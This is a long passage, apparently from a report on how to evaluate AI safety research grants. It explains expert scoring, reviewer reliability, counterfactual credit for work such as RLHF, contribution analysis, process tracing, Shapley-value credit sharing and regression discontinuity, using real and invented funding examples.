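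Before paying a grant, a funder can ask any company or government body that agrees to work with the grantee to choose someone who will answer two questions in confidence three years later: "Do you use this method?" and "Did you start your own trial after reading the test?" If the organisation refuses, the funder at least knows from the start that it may never be able to check the claim.

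## Expert judgement of what the research was worth

Referees can tell the official at UK AISI whether an AI company's engineers read the Stanford test before they changed their training method, but not whether the new method made the models safer or whether the result was worth the money. For that she needs expert reviewers, specialists who score the quality or importance of the work. Funders already use them to choose grants, and asking them again a few years later requires no comparison group. Reviewers can also credit work that no database counts, such as a failed experiment that saved other teams from repeating it.

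### Collecting the scores

The simplest method is to send each reviewer the final reports and a scale, say from 0 to 10, where 5 means "about as useful as we would expect from a grant of this size". Reviewers work alone, so they don't influence each other. But one reviewer may give a 7 to any competent work while another reserves it for the best work of the year.

Panels use *calibration* to make their members' scores more consistent. Before scoring starts, every member scores the same few projects, and they discuss the differences until they roughly agree on what deserves a 7. Then they divide up the remaining projects, usually with at least two members on each, and meet to settle disagreements. In those meetings, a senior or talkative member can sway the others.

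The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with anonymous rounds of scoring. Each expert sends scores and reasons to a facilitator, who returns a summary with the median, the range and the reasons, but no names. The experts can revise their scores, and the rounds continue until the scores stop changing, often after two or three. A junior researcher who gave a 3 where the median was 7 sees the arguments for a higher score without learning that one of them came from a possible future employer. The facilitator should keep the first-round scores, since people may also move towards the median because they are tired of arguing.

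### How assessors learned to score impact

REF assessors first scored impact in 2014, with almost no experience of doing so. Watermeyer interviewed most members of the education and sociology sub-panels, along with chairs and deputy chairs from four sub-panels in the arts and humanities. Nearly all said they had learned on the job, and that with repetition they became more confident and clearer about what to look for. Only one or two doubted they had become more expert. Nobody tested whether their later scores were more accurate, and it is hard to see what anyone could have tested them against.

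Much of what the assessors learned was other people's standards. Sub-panels posted provisional scores, and a main panel covering several disciplines questioned any that stood out. One interviewee remembered being asked whether the sub-panel really had so many top grades when nobody else did. Another said that members had to think about how it would look in the media if philosophy turned out to be the country's most impactful subject. This calibration makes scores consistent, but it also pulls them towards what the assessors already find plausible. For the same reason, a panel that scored both interpretability and AI control might give the two topics similar scores, even if one had achieved far more.

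Assessors also disagreed about how far to follow the chain of effects. If research on teaching had changed a policy, most academics on the panel counted that as impact. Some of the members from outside academia, who tended to be stricter, wanted evidence that the policy had helped pupils. The panel never fully settled the question. A safety funder would have to settle it before scoring starts, because otherwise some reviewers could score whether a company adopted a method while others score whether its models became safer.

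The type of impact often mattered because some types were easier for universities to document. A policy change leaves a written record, and one interviewee who had also helped to write case studies said that writers left out impacts they couldn't prove, even when these may have been greater. Another interviewee had marked only about ten cases in detail and thought that 35 or 40 would have been manageable. Six to eight people could then have scored each case, which would have reduced the influence of any one eccentric assessor.

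### One evaluator and 23 grants

A small funder may not be able to afford a panel. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) sorted the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 by how well they had done, at least two years after they were made. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two online forums, mostly without consulting anyone. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

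| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six grants with little information had also done so, the share would be 74%. Sempere first took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of these grants, he found that several had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find. This seriously limits any evaluation that relies on public information, because over a third of the money went to grants with little information.

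His scale also depends on what "expected" means. Six grants beat expectations and six fell short, which is roughly what reasonable expectations would produce, whatever the grants were worth. A fund that expected very little could score well. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), which announced the April grants, explains that the fund chose them through a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. If the fund had published the votes, an evaluator could have compared each result with a forecast from the time.

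One of the two assessments Sempere published as examples covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he wrote that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change. He couldn't measure those effects, so his rating is mainly about reach.

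The other example was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Sempere rated it as successful as expected. He doesn't speak Russian and relied largely on the organiser, who said the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, after which it supported itself. An expert's rating can therefore be based largely on self-reporting.

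Sempere kept the grant-by-grant version private. He thought most grantees had taken risky bets in good faith, and that a bad public review could hurt them or lead others to treat them poorly. His judgements were speculative, and a mistake might do disproportionate harm to the grantee. He showed the document to some of the fund's members, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. Other readers have only the table and two examples, so they can't tell whether they would have sorted the other 21 grants the same way.

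In the discussion under *Review of Past Grants*, the forum post that criticised the video game grant, one of the fund's managers later wrote that it should publish more retrospective work of this kind. The manager didn't say which commissioned work had disappointed the fund, but it was probably not Sempere's, which he had begun at a colleague's suggestion. Another manager told donors not to expect anyone funding work on the long-term future to produce analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which estimates the cost-effectiveness of global health charities.

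### How steady an expert's judgement is

Experts disagree with one another, and their own judgements change over time. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a forum post that urges newcomers not to take rejection too seriously, includes figures from an anonymous senior safety researcher. This researcher listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed now, often after searching online for what they had done since. Sixty of these people had been junior and already motivated by AI safety when the researcher met them.

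On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, so the researcher had neither overrated nor underrated the group as a whole. Individual changes varied more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.37. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one person in seven moved by more than two points, a large shift given that most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

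These are one person's ratings, so we can't tell from them whether two experts would agree. Some of the 60 will also have changed, and a good judge's scores should change with them. The researcher also guessed the early scores in hindsight, so later knowledge may have biased their memory and made the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

Reviewers of finished work can differ just as widely. The same post reports that a paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received initial scores of 3, 5 and 9 from a conference's reviewers.

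Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tested expert scoring on finished grants by asking six researchers, whose judgement he trusted, to value the nine larger AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. They were asked to value each grant rather than the project it funded, since some projects could have found money elsewhere. Each score therefore includes a judgement of additionality, although a reviewer may know much more about a project's importance than about who else would have funded it.

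The participants first valued the grants in two ways. In one, an app showed them pairs of grants and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the other, they compared similar grants with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. For each comparison, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. In many cases, a participant's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

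About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, though one participant only read the notes. The members made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants. This resembles a Delphi round without the anonymity. The revised estimates mostly agreed, in that their ranges overlapped. For one grant, the narrowest of the six ranges ran from 48 to 90, while another began below zero and stopped at 54. All six overlap only between 48 and 54, and one, from 0.1 to 1,000, is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other estimate.

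Sempere considers this agreement a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have learned the same facts from one another or given in to social pressure. He had also sent them a briefing with some of his own opinions, which may have steered them in the same direction. He suggested that a separate group could make independent estimates, but did not run that test.

Sempere's exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. At that rate, scoring the Alignment Project's 60 grants would take 156 to 294 hours. It could take longer, because Sempere's participants already knew the grants they scored, and the Alignment Project's reviewers would have to read a good deal of mathematics.

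A similar exercise, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six people to value 15 research documents. Their results varied greatly, and so did each person's answers when similar questions were put in different ways. One rater valued the most valuable document at about a hundred thousand times the least valuable, and another at more than a trillion times. Four of the six raters also took part in the Open Philanthropy experiment, so these two small studies drew largely on the same people.

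### What averaging can fix

Using more reviewers reduces the noise. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from consistent differences between projects, as opposed to the quirks of individual reviewers. If a single reviewer's reliability is r, then two reviewers' scores will on average have a correlation of r. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers:

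kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging reviewers' scores works because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Averaging *k* scores divides the variance due to quirks by *k* and leaves the consistent differences between projects unchanged. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.3, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and the average of five has 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. The six to eight assessors per case that the REF interviewee wanted would give between 0.72 and 0.77.

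But high reliability shows only that another set of similar reviewers would give similar scores. Suppose half of the consistent differences in scores reflect the projects' real value, and half reflect a taste the reviewers share, such as a liking for elegant mathematics. Averaging in more reviewers with the same taste would not remove its effect.

| Number of reviewers | Reliability of their average | Share of the variation that reflects real value |
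|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With ten reviewers, the official would have scores that look very reliable, but more than half of their variation would be unrelated to the projects' worth. She couldn't detect this from the scores, because reviewers who share a bias agree with one another just as accurate reviewers do. Discussion makes this worse if it spreads one reviewer's taste to the others before they score. The formula also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so she should apply it only to scores they gave before they talked.

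Shared taste is a particular danger in alignment research. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) contrasts research that people know is good because it works with research that good researchers consider good. Nobody can yet test whether a method will align an AI system far more capable than today's, so the field relies mainly on opinion. The official can reduce the danger by choosing reviewers with different training and different views about where the risks lie. Optimisation theorists with no interest in AI safety could judge whether the Stanford test was sound, and a separate group could judge whether it matters for safety.

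### Who should do the judging

Some critics think the main funders are poorly placed to judge their own grants. One of them helped run competitions for homelessness grants for five years before leading an AI policy advocacy group. In those competitions, applicants could see in advance how they would earn points, for example up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had pledged. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers could not count, and the organisers published the results. The critic looked up the staff of five AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. According to the critic, these funders decide informally and apply no written criteria to most applications for AI governance work. The critic sent all five a draft before publishing and says their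 corrections did not affect the main point.

The critic had raised money from such donors and never learned what they expected of the group, so the account isn't neutral. Still, the complaint matters for evaluation as well as fairness. If a funder writes down its goals for a grant in 2026, reviewers in 2030 can score the result against those goals. Otherwise they have to guess what counted as success, as Sempere did. The critic would let funders depart from their criteria if they explain why in writing, which answers the worry that a points system would exclude unusual projects.

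The MATS staff member who responded to the 2026 audit of training programmes defended the funders. He argued that the main benefit of safety work, a lower risk of catastrophe, cannot be observed in the near term, and that the measures used in its place can mislead. He thinks an evaluator therefore needs detailed technical knowledge of new research and a view of how AI development as a whole is likely to go, and he believes that most people who have both work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). An analyst without that knowledge could count job placements and papers, but might judge the work less well overall than the funder's own staff.

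Others replied that few people in AI safety have any training in impact analysis, and that knowing what is good for AI safety is a different skill from measuring what a programme changed. One pointed out that GiveWell is expert at choosing grants but relies on specialists to measure what health programmes do. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can say how good its assessments are, because it hasn't published them. The staff member agreed that a capable independent team would be better and said he would fund one himself if it weren't an obvious conflict of interest.

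Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, whether the reviewer is the funder or an outside expert. A funder that reviews its own grants has a reason to conclude that it chose well. But it also needs honest answers to decide where its next grants should go, and it may get franker ones if they stay private. An outside expert may want a job with the grantee, money from the funder or more attention for a rival agenda. Sempere left five grants, worth $195,000, out of his evaluation because of perceived conflicts. These made up about a fifth of the money in the two rounds and went to the people closest to him, so the other 23 grants may not have been typical. With several reviewers, each could skip the grants where they had a conflict, and no grant would have to be left out.

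The two camps could also divide the work. An outside evaluator would write the criteria, draw the sample of grants, collect the scores and publish their distribution. Technical experts, including some from Coefficient Giving, would do the scoring but would not control what was published. Sempere's table suggests that a funder can publish useful totals without exposing individual grantees.

### Agreeing on the facts and not on the value

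Technical knowledge does not always settle what a piece of work was worth. The MATS staff member himself gave the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which safety researchers helped to develop. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The technique makes chatbots more helpful and better behaved, which makes them easier to sell.

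In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He rejects arguments that it did more harm than good, but doesn't regard every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment. One commenter on his post argued that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and the commenter guessed that these effects were equivalent to investing about $10 billion in making AI more capable. To someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, that is an enormous harm. Another commenter doubted that RLHF depended on the safety researchers, arguing that John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, would have done it anyway or found something equally good.

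This last argument is about the counterfactual, so it applies to benefit as much as to harm. If there was a 90% chance that someone else would have produced an equally good result in time, the researchers' work added only a tenth of the value it would otherwise have added. If that clears them of most of the blame for the race, they also lose most of the credit for better-behaved chatbots, unless other people would have delivered the commercial gains without the safety benefits.

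Experts who agree on the counterfactual may still disagree about whether the research did good or harm. Two experts could agree on who paid for RLHF, how it changed ChatGPT and how many months earlier RLHF arrived because of the safety researchers. One may think those months gave the world useful practice in steering AI systems, while the other thinks they took away time the world needed to prepare. Similar disputes could arise over tests of what language models can do. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy who launched funding for such tests acknowledged that they might attract investment and speed up AI development, but judged the benefits to be greater.

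Averaging works badly when reviewers disagree about whether a grant did good or harm. Suppose five reviewers score a grant from −10 to 10 and give it 8, 7, 6, −7 and −9. The average is 1, which suggests a mediocre grant, although no reviewer thought it was one. Sempere ran into a technical version of this problem in 2022. He had chosen to average his participants' estimates with the geometric mean, which broke down because some of the estimates were negative. His unit of comparison, a year of Christiano's work, would not suit everyone either, since a reviewer who thinks RLHF was harmful might give some of those years a negative value.

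The official in 2030 could therefore ask each reviewer two questions: "How much did this work change what AI developers do?" and "Was that change good or bad for safety, and why?" If the reviewers agree on the first but disagree on the second, adding more reviewers won't resolve the disagreement. She should publish both groups' scores and reasons, and UK AISI will have to decide which view of AI development it is funding.

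## Testing a causal story: contribution analysis and process tracing

The UK AISI official knows when the Stanford results came out, what the referees confirmed and what the reviewers think the work was worth. She still has to decide whether the grant helped cause the company's change of method. Only a handful of companies train models of that kind, and all of them could have read the paper, so she can't compare this company with others that never saw it. Instead, she can look closely at this one case and check whether each step led to the next.

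Evaluators have two methods for testing a causal story. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, proposed *contribution analysis* around 2000 for government programmes. Political scientists developed *process tracing* to explain single events, such as the outbreak of a war. Both can support a claim of contribution but not of attribution.

### Mayne's six steps

Applied to the Stanford grant, contribution analysis would go roughly like this:

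1. State the question. "Did the grant make AI safer?" is too broad. "Did the Stanford test help to persuade the company to change its training method in 2029?" names a cause, an effect and a date.
2. Write the theory of change, with the assumption behind each step and the outside events that could have produced the same result.
3. Gather evidence on each link, starting with records that already exist.
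4. Assemble the story and mark its weakest links.
5. Seek rival explanations. Another laboratory may have published a similar optimiser in 2028, or the company may have switched because the new method was cheaper to run.
6. Revise. The official collects more evidence where the story is weak, and changes or abandons the story if the evidence goes against it.

The causal story often depends most on the assumptions in step 2. The company's engineers will act on the Stanford results only if they follow academic research on optimisers and believe that a result from small models will hold for much larger ones. The second assumption is doubtful, so the official should find out whether the company ran its own trial on a larger model, and what prompted that trial.

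The evaluator also has to judge the chain as a whole. Suppose it has four links: the grant made the test possible, the engineers read the results, the results prompted a trial, and the trial led to the switch. If she is 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, she should be only 41% sure of the whole story (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it is more likely wrong than right even though each link is probable.

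Mayne thought an evaluator could reasonably claim a contribution if the theory was plausible, the team had done the planned work, the evidence supported the causal chain, and the evaluator had accounted for the other influences. He gave no rule for how much evidence is enough.

### Four kinds of evidence

Process tracing is more rule-based. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates how likely she would be to find it if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four types of test based on these two likelihoods. In the table, the claim is that the Stanford test helped to persuade the company. All the probabilities are invented, and the official initially thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true.

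| Test | Example | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if she finds it | Probability if she looks and doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An engineer from the company attended a talk by the Stanford team | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | Dated records show that the company could have seen the results before it chose | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
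| Smoking gun | A company memo from 2028 gives the test as the reason for starting a trial | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | A full record of the decision shows that the test settled it | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A true claim must pass the hoop test, but many false claims would pass it too, so the dates can disprove the claim but do little to confirm it. Few companies would write such a memo and fewer would show it to an evaluator, so its absence means little, but finding it would be strong evidence for the claim. A full record of the decision would either confirm or disprove the claim, but evaluators rarely get one.

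The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, the same arithmetic that the official used for her referees:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false).

The type of evidence matters when testing a claim, such as the claim that York's guidance on safety cases changed how an industry argues that its systems are safe. Suppose the official thinks this claim is 50% likely to be true, then finds that a technical standard for the industry cites the guidance. She might put the chance of such a citation at 80% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The citation then multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability to 89%. Now suppose she has only praise from a partner whom the programme funded, like the Bosch engineer who was one of its Fellows. Partners might praise the guidance 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time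 if it is false. The praise raises the probability from 50% to only 60%, even though she was more likely to hear it than to find the citation.

Silence from the partner would be more informative than praise. If even a funded partner offers no praise, the probability falls to 20%, close to the 18% it falls to if the standard leaves out the guidance.

If the citation and the praise are independent, together they give odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. They would not be independent if the partner sat on the committee that wrote the standard. The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who started at 10%, because most guidance documents change nothing, would reach only 47% after seeing the citation alone.

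As with referees, evidence that the committee used York's guidance doesn't answer the counterfactual question. If another university had been about to publish something just as good, the committee would still have cited York because York published first. The citation is therefore equally likely whether or not York was replaceable, so it doesn't change the odds that York was. To test whether York was replaceable, she would need evidence such as a rival group's unpublished draft or minutes of the committee discussing alternatives.

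### The Strategic Priorities Fund

A recent public evaluation applied this kind of reasoning to the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831m British fund for research that crosses disciplines or serves the needs of government departments. The fund paid for 34 programmes, chosen in 2018 and 2019. One of them, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, received £33.9m for research closely related to AI safety, on how to design and check autonomous systems so that people can rely on them. Ministers approved the fund on condition that it was rigorously evaluated, and UKRI, which ran the fund, named attribution, displacement and additionality among the difficulties from the start.

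UKRI hired a team led by the consultancy Technopolis, which worked in four phases between 2020 and 2025. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) describes a "theory-based" approach and names neither contribution analysis nor process tracing, but it follows much of Mayne's outline. The team wrote a theory of change, turned its parts into indicators, collected evidence on them and compared the results with a list of expected outcomes. The technical annex, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), details the theory, including the assumptions behind each step (for example, that departments can use research) and outside influences such as Brexit and the pandemic.

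The evidence came from surveys and interviews, with over 280 people in the last phase, and from publication data and grant records. The team also wrote eight case studies and updated them at each stage. It had planned to draw on separate evaluations of the individual programmes, which had a combined budget of about £3m. But only five programmes had finished their final impact evaluations by the cut-off date, though the team had expected at least 12, and the evaluations hadn't covered the fund's own questions systematically.

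The evaluators judged from the case studies that additionality was "high in almost all cases", but they concluded from the spending data that the counterfactual was impossible to measure.

For the spending analysis, the team used software to sort thousands of grants by topic and compared annual funding in 2008–18 with 2019–22. The fund accounted for between 23% and 75% of the growth in seven areas it had targeted. Annual funding for research on modern slavery, for instance, rose from £0.14m to £4.95m, and the fund supplied 23% of the increase. Technopolis points out that some of the fund's money might have reached these areas anyway. It also thinks the fund may have drawn attention to them and so prompted some of the other grants. The first would make the fund's true effect smaller than its share of the growth and the second would make it larger, and the two can't be separated using the spending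 figures.

The case studies also do not always describe what would have happened without the funding. For one programme, on the security of internet-connected devices, the additionality entry records only that the money allowed an existing research centre to continue. The entry for the National Timing Centre is better because it describes an alternative. The partners were already working together, and the fund let them meet a national need sooner and in a more coordinated way. According to Technopolis, the case studies summarise features and achievements and do not evaluate the programmes. Programme leads reviewed seven of the eight drafts, and the evaluators took account of their comments.

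The surveys also relied on people with a stake in the programmes. Of 51 advisory board members, 81% agreed that their programme addressed government priorities that nobody would otherwise have funded. Process tracers would call this "straw in the wind" evidence, since board members would probably say so whether or not it was true.

An earlier phase of the evaluation had found evidence that pointed the other way. Bidders had so little time that they tended to put forward ideas they had already developed with existing partners and that were "looking for a home". Some of those ideas might have been funded elsewhere, but others may have gone unfunded for years because they fell between the remits of the research councils, which is the gap the fund was meant to fill. The history of each bid before 2018 would therefore be good evidence on additionality.

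#### Testing a rival explanation with the same researchers

The strongest part of the evaluation deals with the selection effect, the rival explanation that the fund simply chose researchers who already worked in the way it wanted. The team compared papers from the fund's projects with papers the same researchers had published before joining, and with their other papers published after joining.

| Measure, for papers from 2018 to 2024 | All UKRI papers | Same researchers, before joining | Same researchers, other work after joining | Papers from the fund |
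|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of disciplines among the authors (world average = 1) | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Co-authors from central government (UK average = 1) | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 3.20 |
| Share cited in policy documents (UK average = 1) | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.51 | 1.71 |

The rival explanation fits the first measure better. The fund's papers mix disciplines far more than other UKRI papers do, but hardly more than the same people's earlier work, and the margins of error overlap. Technopolis says that the panels may have picked researchers with this record, and that the fund may have helped to sustain it. On the second measure, selection can't easily explain the jump from 1.30 to 3.20, though 3.20 is a rough estimate (the range is 2.28 to 4.25). Government co-authors were also partly what the fund paid for, since it asked programmes to involve departments. The evidence from policy citations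 falls in between, because the researchers already had a good record and the fund's papers did somewhat better.

A safety funder could run the same test with only a list of grantees and their papers. It would show whether a grant for work on AI control had changed what the grantees studied or had gone to people who were already studying control. In a fast-moving field, a change could still have some other cause.

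#### What it found about autonomous systems

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was not one of the eight case studies, so the evaluation covers it only briefly. The programme appears on a list of those with unusually multidisciplinary projects. One of its projects, on responsibility for autonomous systems, had a team of five whose backgrounds were 3.3 times as varied as the world average. The programme's research hub formed a partnership with Good Systems, an American group, and both now take part in the wider Responsible AI UK network.

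The only policy impact claimed is that the Department for Transport used information from the hub in developing its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan. The evidence comes from interviews with government representatives. The department was a partner in the programme from the beginning, so this is closer to praise from a partner than to a citation in an independent standard. An evaluator could test the claim in an afternoon by checking whether the plan refers to the hub's work. For a stronger test, she would need the department's drafts to see whether a passage changed after the hub sent its advice.

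The evaluation provides no evidence on whether the department would have written much the same plan without the hub, or whether autonomous systems became safer. Across the fund, the evaluators found no evidence of benefits to society beyond the use of its research in policy and practice, and they thought it was early to expect any.

### Fitting the story to the evidence

Critics of both methods object that a persuasive evaluator can make almost any evidence fit the causal story. Technopolis's evaluation of the Strategic Priorities Fund lends this objection some support. One of the fund's aims was to attract more applications that combine disciplines. Of the 2,892 applications that Technopolis examined, 46% covered at least two fields, against 44% elsewhere in UKRI. The share covering three or more fields was lower than elsewhere, at 3.5% against 4.4%. Technopolis nevertheless concluded that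 the fund had helped to drive an increase in research that combines disciplines at every stage, starting with applications.

Among the programmes that ran competitive calls, 57% had introduced new or improved ways of assessing such applications, and the other 43% had carried on as before or had nothing special in place. The evaluators wrote that "one can argue that this is a positive result", but one could equally argue the opposite, because the fund had not set a target in advance.

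One test in the final scorecard was whether programmes had addressed government priorities "that would not have been funded otherwise". The evaluators counted it as met, citing stronger collaboration and greater use by policymakers, while noting that other funding covers many of the same areas. Collaboration and use by policymakers are evidence of good work, but they don't show what would have happened without the fund.

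Technopolis did publish the figures that allow a reader to object, and not all its findings were favourable. It found limited evidence that lessons had spread beyond the partners, and it judged that a fund supplying 1–2% of UKRI's grants was unlikely to change the wider system by itself. The team had also finished its framework in January 2021, more than four years before it collected the final evidence, which limits how far it could change the theory to fit the results. The theory still changed slightly, as the diagram in the annex includes support for the government's Industrial Strategy among the expected features of programmes and the one in the main report leaves it out. Revising the theory is a legitimate part of contribution analysis, as long as readers can see both versions with their dates.

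Putting probabilities on the evidence does not remove the problem. In the earlier example of a standard that cites the guidance, the 10% chance of a citation if the claim is false applies to one standard that the evaluator picked beforehand. Suppose she instead searches ten standards, each with a 10% chance of citing the guidance for some unrelated reason, and reports only that "a standard cites it". If the claim is false, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one citation. If it is true, and makes a citation 80% likely in just one of the ten, her chance is 92%. Finding a citation this way raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 59%, instead of 89%.

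She also chooses which rival explanations to consider, and the 10% is an average over all the ways the claim might be false. Perhaps a York researcher sat on the committee and colleagues added the reference as a courtesy. If she gives this explanation a third of the weight among the rivals, and it would make a citation 70% likely, the average rises from 10% to 30% and the probability of the claim drops from 89% to 73%. An evaluator who doesn't think of the committee's membership will report 89% in good faith, and one whom the funder pays and who hopes for another contract has little reason to keep looking for rival explanations.

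Defenders of these methods can reply that statisticians make choices too, about which companies to compare and which influences to adjust for. But statisticians' choices are easier for others to check, because anyone with the data can try different ones. An evaluator of a single case can get part of the way there:

- She writes down the tests, and the probabilities, before she looks for the evidence, and reports the searches that found nothing.
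- She pays someone who opposed the grant, or who works on a rival method, to write the best alternative explanation and to say what evidence would support it.
- She gives the evidence to two or three outsiders and asks each for probabilities. If one thinks that the citation multiplies the odds by eight and another by two, she reports that the claim is between 67% and 89% likely.

This is too much work for an ordinary grant, but it might be worth it for the one or two claims that a funder is about to base several million pounds of new grants on.

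### Two funders and one success

Even a well-tested causal story does not show how much credit each funder may claim when several contributed to the same success. Timaeus is a useful case because its founder says the MATS fellowship sped up its work by more than a year and Manifund's money by some months.

The two contributions were connected, because Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored the founder at MATS. Without the fellowship, Hubinger might not have known about the project. Richardson presents acting on such inside knowledge as the purpose of regranting. The funding was meant to test whether the agenda was worth pursuing, and Richardson thinks it was.

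The usual way to measure one funder's credit is to compare what happened with what would have happened without its grant, holding everyone else's actions fixed. When funders depend on each other, the credit can add up to more or less than 100%. If two grants are both necessary, removing either one loses the whole result, so each funder gets 100% of the credit and the total is 200%. If either grant would have been enough alone, removing one changes nothing, so each funder gets 0%, even though the result needed funding.

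The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids both results. It imagines the funders arriving one at a time, credits each with what its arrival adds, and averages over every possible order. For funders A and B, where v(A) is the value of the result with A alone and v(AB) the value with both, A's share is

½ × v(A) + ½ × (v(AB) − v(B)).

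| | Both grants necessary | Either grant enough |
|---|---|---|
| Value with A alone, with B alone, with both | 0, 0, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Simple counterfactual credit for each | 100 | 0 |
| Total that the two funders claim | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value for each | 50 | 50 |

Timaeus fits neither column exactly. Suppose that the MATS fellowship alone would have given the field 18 extra months of the group's research by some date, that the Manifund regrant alone would have given none because Hubinger wouldn't have heard of the project, and that together they gave 24. These numbers are invented and loosely based on the founder's two statements. The simple method credits MATS with 24 months and Manifund with 6, for a total of 30, although the two together added only 24. The Shapley value credits MATS with 21 and Manifund with 3.

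The overcounting can lead funders into bad decisions. Suppose two funders each pay $100,000 for a project that needs both grants and is worth $150,000. Each can truthfully report that its $100,000 produced $150,000 of value, even though together they spent $200,000. With Shapley values, each would report $75,000 of value for its $100,000, so both would see the loss.

But the Shapley value is a poor guide to a funder's next grant. If someone else has already fully funded a project, a second grant adds nothing, whatever share of the credit the formula would later assign to it. If the other funder has already paid its half and can't get it back, the missing $100,000 buys $150,000 of value. The simple counterfactual is the right basis for a decision, provided that the funder knows what the others will do. The Shapley value is better for adding up successes across funders afterwards.

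The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If the fellowship and the regrant were both necessary, MATS and Manifund get half each. If the founder's own team counts too, each of the three gets a third. If the team is left out but the four regrantors count separately, and all four were needed, MATS's share falls to a fifth and Manifund's rises to four-fifths.

A full Shapley calculation for the Alignment Project would require the fund's value under all 65,536 combinations of its sixteen backers, nearly all of them hypothetical. If each additional pound buys equally good research, however, each backer's Shapley value is proportional to the money it gave. That supports dividing impact claims in the same way as papers, though the assumption gives too much credit to backers whose money paid for the weakest projects. The backers could publish a single list of tested claims, and each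 could quote it alongside its share of the money.

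## Comparing funded applicants with those who just missed

Funders usually keep the proposals and contact details of applicants they reject, and often their scores. An evaluator can use these records to follow up *near-miss applicants*, who scored just below the line for funding or admission. They wanted the same support at the same time as the winners, so finding out what happened to them can supply part of the missing comparison.

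### From a cut-off to an estimate

The standard way to do this is *regression discontinuity*, which sits at level 4 of the Maryland scale. It needs a score, a cut-off and an outcome for people on both sides. Take an invented fellowship that scores its applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Eighteen months later, an evaluator looks up which applicants work in AI safety and proceeds as follows:

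1. She plots each applicant's outcome against their score.
2. She fits one line through the rejected applicants and another through the admitted ones.
3. She extends both lines to 70. If the rejected applicants' line reaches 30% there and the admitted applicants' line starts at 50%, the gap of 20 points is her estimate of the fellowship's effect.

The evaluator needs to fit a line on each side of the cutoff because applicants with higher scores would probably have done better anyway. Suppose the cutoff is 70, and the share of applicants working in AI safety rises from 10% at a score of 50 to 30% just below 70, then from 50% at 70 to 65% at 90. If applicants are spread evenly over that range, 57.5% of those admitted and 20% of those rejected end up in the field. The difference between those averages is 37.5 percentage points, nearly double the 20-point effect at the cutoff.

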